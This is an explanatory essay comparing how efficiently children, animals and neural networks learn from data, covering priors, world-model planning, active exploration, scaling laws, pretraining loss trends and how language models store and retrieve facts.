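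The networks needed many exposures to that speech. At the end of each simulated day, they trained again on speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be chosen, to roughly imitate how the brain replays experiences during sleep. Coral's network learned words poorly with one to five exposures to each day's material, and more repetition stopped helping only after 25 to 30. Nobody knows how often a child's brain replays a day's speech, so it is unclear whether the network and the child had similar numbers of exposures.

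With 30% of the daily speech, Coral's network learned only 80 of the 649 words by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none. Ten per cent of Coral's speech is about 83,000 words a month, slightly below the bottom of Frank's range for real children. Children in very quiet homes do learn to talk, usually more slowly, so the network probably learned less efficiently than they do. The comparison isn't exact, because the network might have learned more from the smaller amounts of speech with other settings.

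Raviv and colleagues made the networks' task easier than a child's in one way, by replacing the noisy recordings with clean speech that a computer generated from the transcripts. But the networks were also at a disadvantage, because they received only sounds and had no way to learn what any word refers to.

### Learning through a child's eyes

Vong, Wang and colleagues tested whether a network can connect words with things in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of six and 25 months. The network learned to match still frames from the video with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. It had no built-in knowledge of language.

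When the researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did about as well as a similar model trained on 400 million pictures with captions. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and contained around 250,000 words, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*. So a network can learn what some common words refer to from far less data than a child receives.

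Most of the test words were ones the child's family used often, for things that appeared often in the video, and a small amount of data is most useful for learning words like these. The network was also given written words, so it never had to find where one word ends and the next begins. Children have to do this when they learn from speech, as Vong told PsyPost in *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child*. Unlike children, the network also couldn't point at things or ask questions. Vong and Lake later repeated the work with recordings of all three children in the same collection, and with several types of network. These networks also learned to match words with pictures, so the original result didn't depend on one child's experience.

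Animals allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood raised chicks in chambers that contained a single object. They built virtual copies of the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around. They trained vision transformers, which take in pictures instead of text, on these images. The networks learned without labels, by treating images close together in time as related.

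Both the chicks and the networks could recognise the object from angles they had never seen. The vision transformers learned this from the views available in one bare chamber, although they are reputed to need millions of pictures. The images came from a moving viewpoint, so each view differed only slightly from the one before, and the networks could learn how an object's appearance changes with the angle. Collections of unrelated photographs don't provide this information. The networks' success is more impressive because they started from random weights, whereas the chicks may have been born with some ability to recognise objects. But recognising one object from several sides is a small part of what a chick learns in its first weeks, and a much smaller part of what a child learns.

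## What explains the human advantage on new rules

People usually learn an unfamiliar rule from fewer examples than a network trained from scratch. Researchers have proposed four main causes: people start with useful assumptions, they plan by imagining what will happen, they choose what to try next, and their brains are much larger than the networks. Experiments give some support to all four, though the evidence for size is weaker. Some researchers think these causes don't explain the whole difference, and that only a new learning algorithm could close the rest.

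### Prior knowledge

Researchers can measure how much prior knowledge helps people by changing a task so that the knowledge no longer applies. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) did this with a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, fetches a key and opens a door. The players weren't told the goal, and they finished in 1.8 minutes on average. The researchers then made new versions, mostly by redrawing the game, that kept the same layout and shortest route, and gave each version to 120 new people.

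| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with coins for monsters and fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space is textured, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
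| Objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Players can infer some of a game's rules from a picture of a key. With the normal graphics, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

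People still learned much faster than a machine when these cues were hidden. In a smaller game, 40 people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics, and another 40 needed about 6,500 with the cues hidden. A reinforcement learning program that got extra reward for finding surprising things needed about 4 million in both versions. Hiding the cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. Some of the remaining advantage probably came from prior knowledge that new graphics can't remove, as *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out. For example, the players still knew that objects persist and that things fall. The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but it can't show that prior knowledge explains the whole advantage.

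Priors can also make people perform worse. Dubey and colleagues built a game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach and gave a program, EMPA, some of the assumptions that people have. These are that a game contains several kinds of object, that objects of one kind behave alike, that things happen when objects touch, and that a game ends when the last object of some kind disappears. With ten kinds of object, these assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 sets of rules, so specifying one takes about 125 bits.

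EMPA can find the right set of rules quickly because each collision between two objects eliminates every set that predicts a different result. It also assumes that collisions between the same two kinds of object always have the same effect, so seeing one is often enough. Ten kinds of object make only 45 pairs of different kinds, so a few dozen collisions can determine most of the rules.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games, 20 people to a game. Everyone saw the objects as plain coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight. People usually learned a game within a few hundred moves. The researchers measured efficiency by combining the share of levels won with levels won per move. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds of the games. A standard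 network that learns from rewards was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

The result shows that assumptions like these are enough to learn games of this type as quickly as people do. But EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret a picture. The researchers also wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses for its guesses, so the true rules were always among the possibilities. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work when that language fits the games less closely.

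Networks can also acquire a prior from training, sometimes on data that have little to do with the task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on 160 million tokens of grid patterns before training it on any text. Each pattern came from a different random rule, which the model had to infer to predict what came next. The model then learned from ordinary text up to 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of web pages. The gain is small compared with the gaps in the game experiments, but it shows that a network can learn a general tendency to infer rules.

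### Planning in a learned model of the world

A learner can get more from each real experience by working out how the world behaves and then practising in imagination. Its world model is the part that predicts what will happen. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes three uses for world models: adding imagined moves to the training data, improving a player over long imagined sequences, and looking ahead before each real move.

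The usual test is Atari 100k, in which a program gets 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a system that starts with random weights and learns four things:

- how to turn the screen into a compact internal state
- what state and how many points will follow an action
- which actions look promising
- how many points to expect from a given state

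Before each move, the system predicts the consequences of several actions and spends most of its search on the ones that look best. It then trains itself to predict the result of that search without searching, so its next search starts from better predictions.

The system can learn from two hours of play because it reuses each moment many times. It stores its past play and later searches again from old moments with its current, improved model, so it learns what a stronger player would have done. Early in training, while its predictions are still poor, it relies on the points it actually scored.

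Researchers set a random player's score at 0 and the human score at 1. The human scores are fixed averages for professional players, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). On this scale, EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The mean is flattering, because three games supply more than half of it:

| Game | EfficientZero V2's score (people = 1) |
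|---|---|
| Breakout | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 7.4 |
| Frostbite | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 0.001 |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. On nine games, people beat all nine systems that Wang and colleagues compared. Those games were Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that most of them require players to explore large mazes or to wait a long time for a reward. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports that a later world-model system, DIAMOND, scored 33 on Freeway, compared with 30 for people.

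Planning explains only part of this success. BBF, another system in the comparison, never looks ahead before it moves, yet it had a mean score of 2.25 and a median of 0.92. It used a large network, reused old data heavily and practised predicting its own future internal states. Much of the gain therefore comes from learning more from stored experience.

Byrnes, who has long followed this research, argues that imagined practice should be counted. For example, AlphaZero learned chess and similar games from some 40 million games against itself. Even if a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest "in its head", he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person replaying a memory is also not paying attention to anything new, so in people, replay takes the place of some experience. The objection is a good one for comparing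 learning algorithms, but an engineer with little data and plenty of computers can easily add imagined practice.

Minecraft requires longer plans. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 became the first program to find diamonds without human examples. It found them within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed.

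*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) then introduced Dreamer 4, which learns without playing the real game. It learns to predict the game from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, copies the players, and then improves by practising inside its own predictions. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of one-hour attempts and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. A previous system that copied players from 270,000 hours of video did much worse, despite having about a hundred times as much data. Still, 2,541 hours is more than a year of full-time play.

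Planning may matter most when the goal changes. Lake and colleagues expected that someone who can play the Atari game Frostbite could pursue a new goal in the game with little or no further practice, because people can apply what they know about it to any goal. A network that has learned only which action earns the most points would have to learn again.

### Choosing what to try next

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a program accepts every number from 1 up to some hidden limit below 1,000. A learner that receives random numbers marked "accepted" or "rejected" needs about 59 to be 95% sure of misjudging no more than 5% of numbers. A learner that chooses can test 500 first, then about 250 or 750, depending on the result, and so on. After five tests, only about 31 numbers, or 3% of the range, could still be the limit.

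EMPA similarly looks for two kinds of object that it has never seen touch and plans a route to bring them together. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this with largely random exploration, EMPA failed about as many games as the standard network did. In many of the games, a player has to fetch a key or push several boxes before anything informative happens, and random moves almost never produce the right sequence. EMPA still had all its assumptions about objects in this test, so good priors are not enough if a learner never sees the events that would distinguish between its hypotheses.

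Prior knowledge also helps a learner choose what to test. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) gives the example of a farmer who has two fertilisers and can run only one trial. If the farmer knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, the best trial uses them together, because the result gives information about both. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.9 and the trial has no random error, one trial removes 95% of this farmer's uncertainty. A farmer who thinks the effects are unrelated can expect a trial to remove only half. The concept has no value if the effects really are unrelated, and its value approaches zero as the number of trials grows.

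However, active choice can't explain the whole human advantage, because people also learn quickly from examples that someone else has chosen. In the number game, they recognised the powers of two from four numbers they had not picked. Machines can also be built to explore. Agent57, which gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, including some in which ordinary networks learn almost nothing. But it needed far more than two hours of play on each game.

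### The size of the network

If one connection between nerve cells counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large as *The data black hole at the center of AI* guesses a leading model to be. Larger models need less data to reach the same level of performance, and researchers have a formula for how much less:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published the formula in 2022 in a paper usually called Chinchilla, and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants in 2024.

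Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed compute budget, a developer can only make the model larger by training it on less data. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would reduce it by as much as 1% more data. Adding 1% more parameters shrinks the size term, A/N^α, by about α per cent, and adding 1% more data shrinks the data term, B/D^β, by about β per cent. The size term at that point is therefore β/α times the data term, or 0.82 times with the Chinchilla constants.

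With unlimited parameters, the size term would disappear, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its value without increasing the loss. Because the data term changes slowly with D, the model would need only 1/8.5 of the data, since 1.82^(1/0.28) is about 8.5. A and B cancel out, so the answer is the same for any model that starts at the best balance.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) |
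|---|---|---|
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Saving in data with unlimited parameters | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

With the Chinchilla constants, a model 20 times as large, the guessed size of the brain, would need only about 4.5 times less training data. A leading model trains on at least 75,000 times as many tokens as a person receives words by age 18, so by this formula, size explains very little of the difference.

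Adding parameters saves more data when a model is too small for its data. If the size term were three times as large as the data term, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 140. This may apply to self-driving cars, because the network that steers has to fit on the car's computer. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that Tesla's current computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than the number of connections in the brain. Self-driving companies may be using enormous amounts of driving data partly to make up for a small network.

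The formula may not apply to brains. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to language models with up to 16 billion parameters, and the brain has thousands of times more connections than that. The saving also depends heavily on the constants: if α and β were both 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 1,000. Nobody knows how many parameters one connection is worth, and some researchers have needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a single nerve cell in detail. Finally, the loss in the formula measures skill at predicting text. Language models have probably been better at this than people since about 2022, so equal loss doesn't mean equal understanding.

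A recent experiment with Atari games suggests that a larger network can do worse when data are scarce. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) gave three versions of BBF two hours of play on each game. The original, with about 39 million parameters, scored 0.84 on an average that ignores the best and worst quarters of the results and sets the human score at 1. A version with 210 million parameters scored 0.72, probably because it fitted its few examples too closely. Five networks of the original size, which averaged their predictions, scored 0.96. The researchers didn't adjust the other training settings for the single large network, so it might have done better if they had. Still, if the brain's size helps it to learn from little data, it probably also has a way to avoid fitting its few examples too closely.

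### Three explanations of the remaining gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel concludes from the scaling formula that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". According to the formula, a model of unlimited size would need about ten times less data, but he thinks people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than current models. He also argues that most recent progress in AI has come from more and better data. Freely available models trail the best ones by only about four months, which he takes as a sign that data matter most, because a competitor can collect another model's answers but can't copy its training methods. That evidence is fairly weak, since methods also spread through published papers and people who change jobs.

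*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes nearly the opposite view. It attributes most of the gap to comparing educated people with networks that start untrained, or large brains with small networks, and predicts that known methods will close most of the rest. For example, training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having four times as much text. The essay also cites a method by Yang and colleagues (2025), in which a model learns to write new documents related to those it already has. The method produced up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. According to the essay, developers have made little use of such methods because new text has been cheaper than the extra computation.

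Unlimited parameters and four passes over the text would together reduce the text needed about 34-fold, leaving a gap of more than 2,000-fold in Patel's figures unexplained. But models need much of that text to learn rare facts, and small networks have learned most English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, so the total is a poor measure of how efficiently models learn rules. Patel's case is stronger for new skills, which a trained model still needs hundreds of experts to learn.

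Byrnes thinks that the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. One reason he gives is that no existing algorithm could match a teenager at driving, even with the same life experience and 30 hours of practice. He also says that the brain learns continuously and plans in a model of the world, and that its circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers. He thinks that explaining the brain's efficiency by its size is coherent but wrong.

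The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, trained on about two years of varied real driving, would learn to drive as well as a person. Two years is far more than 30 hours, though less than a teenager's total experience. Nobody has run this experiment, so the estimate is a guess. The essay also suggests the brain is unlikely to have a much better way of adjusting its connections than networks do, since biology works under constraints that computers don't have.

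The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. The discussion below the essay includes a concession, made in its defence, that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, particularly for world models that a learner can reuse in new tasks. The larger disagreement is about how much computing power is needed. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level intelligence, while the essay's estimate is at least a thousand times higher. Byrnes says his guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, so evidence about sample efficiency does little to settle the question.

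In the ARC test games, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar rules in no more moves than people typically need, so a large pretrained model can already learn some new rules quickly from its input. Models are still bad at making such learning permanent, since fine-tuning takes more exposures and often leaves them unable to use what they have learned. If there is an undiscovered algorithm, it probably has more to do with lasting learning than with working out rules.

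### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

Patel also writes that it is unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published pretraining losses for the company's models that seem at first to settle the question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a better predictor, which is mathematically equivalent to a better way of compressing data.

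Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

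A lower loss is evidence of better data efficiency only if the model reached it with the same amount of data or less. A larger network, more text and a better training method can each reduce loss, and a graph of loss against release date doesn't separate their effects. Under the scaling formula, each tenfold increase in data cuts the data term only by about half, so steady growth should reduce loss by less and less. This suggests that something did change, but it could have been a sudden increase in scale.

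In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw proposes an explanation of this kind. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The timing fits, because the loss started to fall faster at about the time of the first model that OpenAI described as the result of two years' work. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the explanation that others have to improve on.

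In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently. That is different from using data more efficiently, and it can even lead developers to use more data. If a new method halves the cost of processing each token, a developer can lower a model's loss by training it on twice as many tokens for the same money.

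## How neural networks learn and store facts

Training on more text lowers a model's loss partly because the extra text repeats facts that the model has not yet learned. A network has to store each arbitrary fact in its weights. How well it stores a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text, how many different wordings it appears in, and how much else the weights have to store.

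### From a sentence to an answer

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and trained networks from scratch on their biographies. One biography began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." There were 67,200 possible birth dates. A network that has learned the range of dates but nothing about Anya gives the right date a probability of about 1 in 67,200, so its loss on the date is about 16 bits.

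Each exposure to the sentence adjusts the weights to reduce this loss a little. The same weights are also used to predict everyone else's birthday, so later adjustments can undo part of the gain. After enough exposures, the model predicts the right date with a loss close to zero, and the weights hold about 16 bits of information about Anya's birthday.

A network that can complete a sentence from its training text may still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on one six-sentence biography of each person, with the sentences always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the networks on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The networks could recite the biographies but answered almost no test questions correctly, and neither a larger network nor longer training helped. Accuracy rose sharply when the training text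 described each person in several wordings or put the sentences in a different order each time.

The networks' internal states suggest why. In a fixed biography, Anya's employer always follows the same birthday, home town and university, so a network can predict the employer from that whole passage. A question containing only her name is then not enough to retrieve the answer. When the wording and order vary, her name is the only reliable clue, so the network learns to link each fact to it.

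Not every fact needs to be presented in varied ways. Varied biographies of some people also made the networks better at answering questions about people with only one biography. Mixing the questions about half of the people into the training text from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one fixed biography.

### How often a model has to meet a fact

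In real training data, some facts appear millions of times and others once. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects a model's answers to quiz questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

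These counts overstate the number of exposures. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents probably gave BLOOM about three exposures to the fact.

Questions about rare facts might be harder for reasons other than rarity. To check, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Accuracy fell on the questions that had lost many documents. People who were given the necessary text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The number of exposures therefore seems to be a cause of the difference in accuracy.

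Later models follow the same pattern. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared models' answers about places and institutions with the number of people who read the matching Wikipedia pages, as a rough measure of how much gets written about them. Across 78 questions, the correlation with the share of models that answered correctly was 0.77. Li also found that a famous subject doesn't make every fact about it easy:

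| Wikipedia editions covering the subject | Models that knew its name | Models that knew its founding year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Learning a fact depends on how often the text states that particular fact. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge while very few give the year it opened. Li had no access to the training data, so Li's evidence is weaker than the counts made by Kandpal and colleagues, but it covers much more recent models.

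Larger networks learn more from the same exposures. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rare facts. This forecast is weak because it extrapolates a trend to a model more than 5,000 times the size of the largest they tested.

### Competition from other text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of fact a network can store per parameter after different numbers of exposures. They also mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. Converted to bits per parameter, their results are roughly as follows:

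| Exposures to each useful fact | Useful text only | Useful text mixed with junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | – | 0.3 |
| 600 | – | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.8 |

When the networks saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk text cut their capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same marker in front of every useful passage, much like putting a website's name before its text, and the junk cut capacity by only a factor of two. The networks learned to prioritise the marked text without being told what the marker meant.

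Training on new material can also make a model forget. Li cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that models lose facts over successive stages of fine-tuning. The new training changes the same weights that store old facts, and nothing in it protects an old fact unless that fact comes up again.

### Memorising a string in one or two passes

Some large models can reportedly repeat a string word for word after one or two passes through the training data. This does not necessarily contradict the figure of 1,000 exposures, because one pass can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that one pass through Wikipedia might expose a model a thousand times to the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, and one pass through a large web crawl might do so a million times.

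The 1,000 exposures are also what a network needs to reach its storage limit, which is much harder than storing one string. A network with twice as many parameters per bit needs only about 100. A large model memorising a single new string has far more spare capacity than that, and if the string is ordinary prose, the model can already predict most of it. One or two large updates could then be enough, although Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test this.

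Reciting a text is easier than using the facts in it. The networks in the 2023 experiment repeated whole biographies but could not answer questions about where the people in them had worked. A model that memorises a passage in one pass may therefore still need many exposures, in varied wording, before it can use the facts.

### Facts learned in one direction

Varied wording doesn't help a model recall a fact in reverse if every version mentions the two things in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote each fact in 30 ways without changing the order, then asked the model for each half of the fact given the other.

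| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Berglund and colleagues tried larger sets of facts and several model sizes, and they included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn the pattern, but none of these changes helped. The fine-tuned models that learned the chess ranking in Han and McClelland's experiment failed on reversed statements in the same way.

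This happens because training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A but does nothing to make A more likely after B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified network, in which one block of weights links A to B and another links B to A. If the network trains only on "A is B", the second block stays at zero. A model that has "A is B" in its input can easily answer the reverse question, because both names are there and it can apply a rule it has already learned.

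The effect seems to reach well-known facts too. When asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named, it could identify their child only 33% of the time. Text about Cruise sometimes mentions his mother, but few texts start with her. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to discuss private individuals. They saw a similar gap in Meta's Llama models, which had no such training.

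Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even trillions of training tokens don't remove the problem, because many facts are so rare that they may appear in only one order. They propose training on each text a second time with its words reversed but names kept intact, so that the model also has to predict A from B.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two other remedies that hide words for the network to fill in. One uses BERT, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. The other gives an ordinary language model a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the full sentence. Most facts in training appeared in both orders, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one order.

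| Material | Ordinary training | Network that reads both ways | Gapped copy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |

Whenever the researchers stopped hiding A, so the network never had to predict it, accuracy on the reverse questions fell to zero. The networks' internal states for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, which suggests that the networks stored the two directions as separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might have missed a more complicated link between them. If the entries really are separate, learning a fact in both directions takes more room in the weights as well as more examples.

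### How many bits a parameter can hold

The 2024 experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li produced the best-known estimate of how much a network can store, about two bits per parameter. Because they had invented the facts, they could calculate exactly how many bits a perfect record would need:

| Fact about a person | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
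| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Main subject at university | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also included the city each person worked in, but this adds no bits because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. With ten million people, recording which names exist takes about four more bits per person, so the biographies contain about 516 million bits in total.

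Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits a network had stored by subtracting its remaining loss on the facts from the total information in the biographies. They trained networks of one million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to ten million people, showing them each fact 1,000 times. The fullest networks stored 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. A network with one parameter for every 1.8 bits of information learned nearly all the facts, so the ten million biographies need about 290 million parameters.

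The result barely depended on the network's shape. Even networks without feed-forward layers, which many researchers consider the main store of facts, came close to two bits per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to eight bits each did not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to four cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate to be more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

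Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. They measured the amount memorised as the number of bits saved by using the trained network to compress the strings. As they added more strings, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

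The two estimates probably differ because Morris and colleagues counted everything that helped to reproduce the strings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also had to learn the sentences that expressed the facts, in wording varied enough for the networks to answer questions later.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can memorise about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, that is about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it cannot keep most of the details of its training text. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text memorise individual passages until they reach capacity, and then increasingly learn general patterns instead.

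### Whether capacity grows faster than size

The October 2026 paper *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* seems to challenge these figures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could memorise a given number of random facts without a mistake. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", and every person, place or relation had its own token. The researchers trained each network for up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searched widely for the best training settings.

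They found that the number of facts a network can store grows exponentially with its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. In tests with 45 to 49,920 facts, doubling the number of facts required only about two more units of width. The largest set needed a width of about 19. A network of that width has only 4,617 weights in its processing layers, fewer than one for every ten facts.

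However, this count leaves out the table that stores a row of numbers for each token. With 16,640 entities, the table has more than 300,000 parameters, 99% of the network's total. When Basareh and colleagues include the table, they get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger sets of facts, almost exactly what Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

In another experiment, they shrank the table by reducing the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. The required width rose from 6 to 45. These figures work out at about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one, so capacity per parameter fell only slightly when the processing layers had to hold the facts. Real language models are closer to the small-table case because they have a fixed vocabulary and build most names from several tokens.

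Basareh and colleagues found that training settings matter a great deal. Their networks needed far more parameters when they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per update, as earlier studies had done. Patterns in the facts also helped. Networks needed less width for symmetric relations, such as "sibling of", when the training data gave both directions. Storing both directions apparently doesn't always take twice the room, although Coda-Forno and colleagues found no sign that their networks shared storage between the two.

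### Testing many models on obscure facts

If every fact a model stores takes up room, the number of obscure facts it stores should roughly indicate its size. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this idea with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask when a university or museum was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one of their papers, systems or colleagues.

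Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by giving them to six models of increasing size, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six got right. Li later removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrong. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

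Li then scored 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. On the fitted line, a model with one billion parameters scores about 24% and one with a trillion scores about 72%. Size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Letting models reason before answering added only about two points on average. This is because reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact it has stored but can't supply one it hasn't.

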